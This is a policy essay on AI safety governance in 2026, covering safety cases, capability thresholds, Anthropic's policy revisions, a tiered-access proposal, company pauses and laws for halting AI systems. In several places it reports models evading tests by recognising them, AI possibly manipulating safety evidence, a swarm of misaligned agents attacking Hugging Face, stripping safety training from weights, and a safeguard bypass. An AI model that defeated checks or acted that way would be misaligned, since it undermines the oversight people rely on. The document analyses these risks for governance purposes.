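Suppose a small shop wants to show that its AI agent can't lose more than $10,000 a day on wrong refunds. A safety case based on limits in the payment system would be better than one based on the agent's low error rate, which might change tomorrow. The shop could show that the system rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 200 refunds a day. If both limits work, the claim is true however badly the agent behaves. The shop then needs evidence only about the limits, which are much easier to test than the agent.

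Arguments about the most capable models are usually more complex. Anthropic's August risk report makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, each of which alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

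As with backups, combining weak evidence works only if the pieces don't fail together. If four checks each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all four miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the model can defeat all four checks by recognising a test, they could all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, in which Claude's own safety is in question. Anthropic's policy warns more generally that once AI has automated research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a safety case and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

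When nobody can show whether a model is safe, whether the developer can go ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer has to wait if it must show that the risk is acceptable, but can go ahead if a regulator must show that the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers carry the burden and make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. But in the United States, developers mostly have to convince only themselves. According to Perez, the president's executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise requiring government approval before release.

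### Where thresholds fail

Tests can miss what a model can do, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested. It is also hard to set a threshold in advance without knowing which test will determine whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic admits that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide this. In practice, its thresholds are descriptions that people at the company have to interpret.

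Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One revision clarified the term "doubling", which readers had noticed could refer either to the rate of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic says this did not significantly change the substance. Revising a policy is sensible when people learn something new, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons that make the changes easy to find. But if a company can reword a threshold as it approaches it, the threshold does not bind the company the way a pollution limit binds a factory.

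The February version changed much more. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

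This argument could be correct, but every company can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic has partly addressed this with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that some commitments remain unconditional, such as keeping at least the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

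A threshold based on capability alone also leaves out most of the formula for harm. A model gets the same test score whether its owner runs ten copies or 10,000, and whether or not a person approves each action. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a group of about 700, and a test of one agent might not have revealed what they would do together. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem, because its threshold for misaligned systems depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to, as well as on what it can do. But none of the four thresholds depends on how many copies are running or how many actions each one takes per hour.

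### Grading systems by more than capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes grading AI systems by capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and using the grade to decide who can use them. Tier 1 systems would be for learning, and anyone could download them. Tier 2 systems would be for research and development, with more checks on users as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3 systems, with full records and no downloadable weights.

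The scale for autonomy has five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single exchange, with a person confirming |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Acts for long periods with authority over outside actions |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment |

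Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if it is only moderately capable, as does use in a field such as defence, finance or critical infrastructure. A system goes in the highest tier that any one of the four criteria indicates, so a developer can't get a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

Toh and Jain would keep the weights of Tier 3 systems private because people who have a model's weights can remove its safety training. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model would therefore reveal little about the altered copies.

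The proposal grades systems on autonomy and setting as well as capability, which is better than grading capability alone, but it seems too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A simple refund agent that works without approval could end up in Tier 3, and a shop would then have to be vetted to use it. A system that is moderately high on all four criteria stays in Tier 2, even though the risks multiply. The number of copies doesn't directly affect the grade.

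Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. Their scheme covers who may use a system, so it would need to work alongside rules for developers.

### What companies did in 2026

In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar call. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

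Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also committed his company to the first step.

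The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

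At least one company has held back a product after its own tests. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case shows that a company can enforce its own rules against its commercial interest, but not that it always will. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

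On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't easily check when training would otherwise have begun.

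Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is a small restriction. If the company trained such a model every 60 days, and each one made research 20% faster than the one before, the wait would reduce the research done in those 60 days by about 4%, since staff could still use the previous model. Lotz reports that Amodei sees the wait as only a small first step towards a speed limit.

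Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy of competing to build the most advanced models while showing that responsible practices are possible. He hopes that others will copy these practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify the strategy. If he is right, other companies could copy Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe.

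### What the law requires

Amodei's second essay also proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development of the most advanced AI. The law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. The United States currently has no federal law on when or how to stop an AI system.

Of the 40 instruments Perez surveyed, seven have binding requirements about stopping, and all seven are laws or regulations. He counted laws once they had passed, and several were not yet in force.

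| Law | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Users of high-risk systems must be able to interrupt them, and must suspend them in some cases; the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market |
| South Korea's older informatization law | Heads of central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| South Korea's AI law of 2026 | A minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties |
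| Vietnam's AI law | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require suspension or recall |
| China's rules of 2023 and 2026 (two instruments) | The provisions cover services; under the 2023 rules, regulators can suspend one |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A developer must in some cases revoke a customer's right to use a system |

Only the EU Act, the older South Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete.

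The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a developer refuses an order to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to withholding or withdrawing a model if they can't determine that its risks are acceptable, but each company makes that decision itself.

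The stop function applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The person overseeing one must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Public authorities can't press that button, but they can order a company to correct or recall a system that breaks the rules. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply, far longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million.

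Perez finds that US state laws require reporting, assessments or disclosure from companies, but don't give officials the power to halt a running system. California's SB 53, the best known, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. SB 53 gives some legal force to otherwise voluntary promises. But Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy would not necessarily break the law.

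A US government order has nevertheless led a developer to withdraw two models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way around the safeguards but published no specific finding. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models were just as capable. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

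Anthropic's own policy has published thresholds but no outside enforcer. In this case, the government could enforce a stop but had published no threshold from which the company could have learned in advance what to avoid. The government also relied on export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and would be an awkward basis for stopping a model that endangers Americans.

### A third of the budget

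In their 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No reliable estimate exists of how much they spend now. The paper put safety at 1% to 3% of AI publications, but that figure is old and doesn't measure spending. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he doesn't give a number.

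Even if a company opened its accounts, the share of its research spending that goes to safety could vary widely depending on what it counts as safety. Suppose it spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on alignment, $700 million on filters against misuse and $1 billion on protecting its models from theft. Its safety share is about 3% if only alignment counts, 11% if the filters count too, and 22% if protection from theft also counts. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is even harder to classify, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

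Evaluators with employee-level access could use one definition to count staff and computing time at every company. But Amodei's September essay does not list checking budgets among their tasks.
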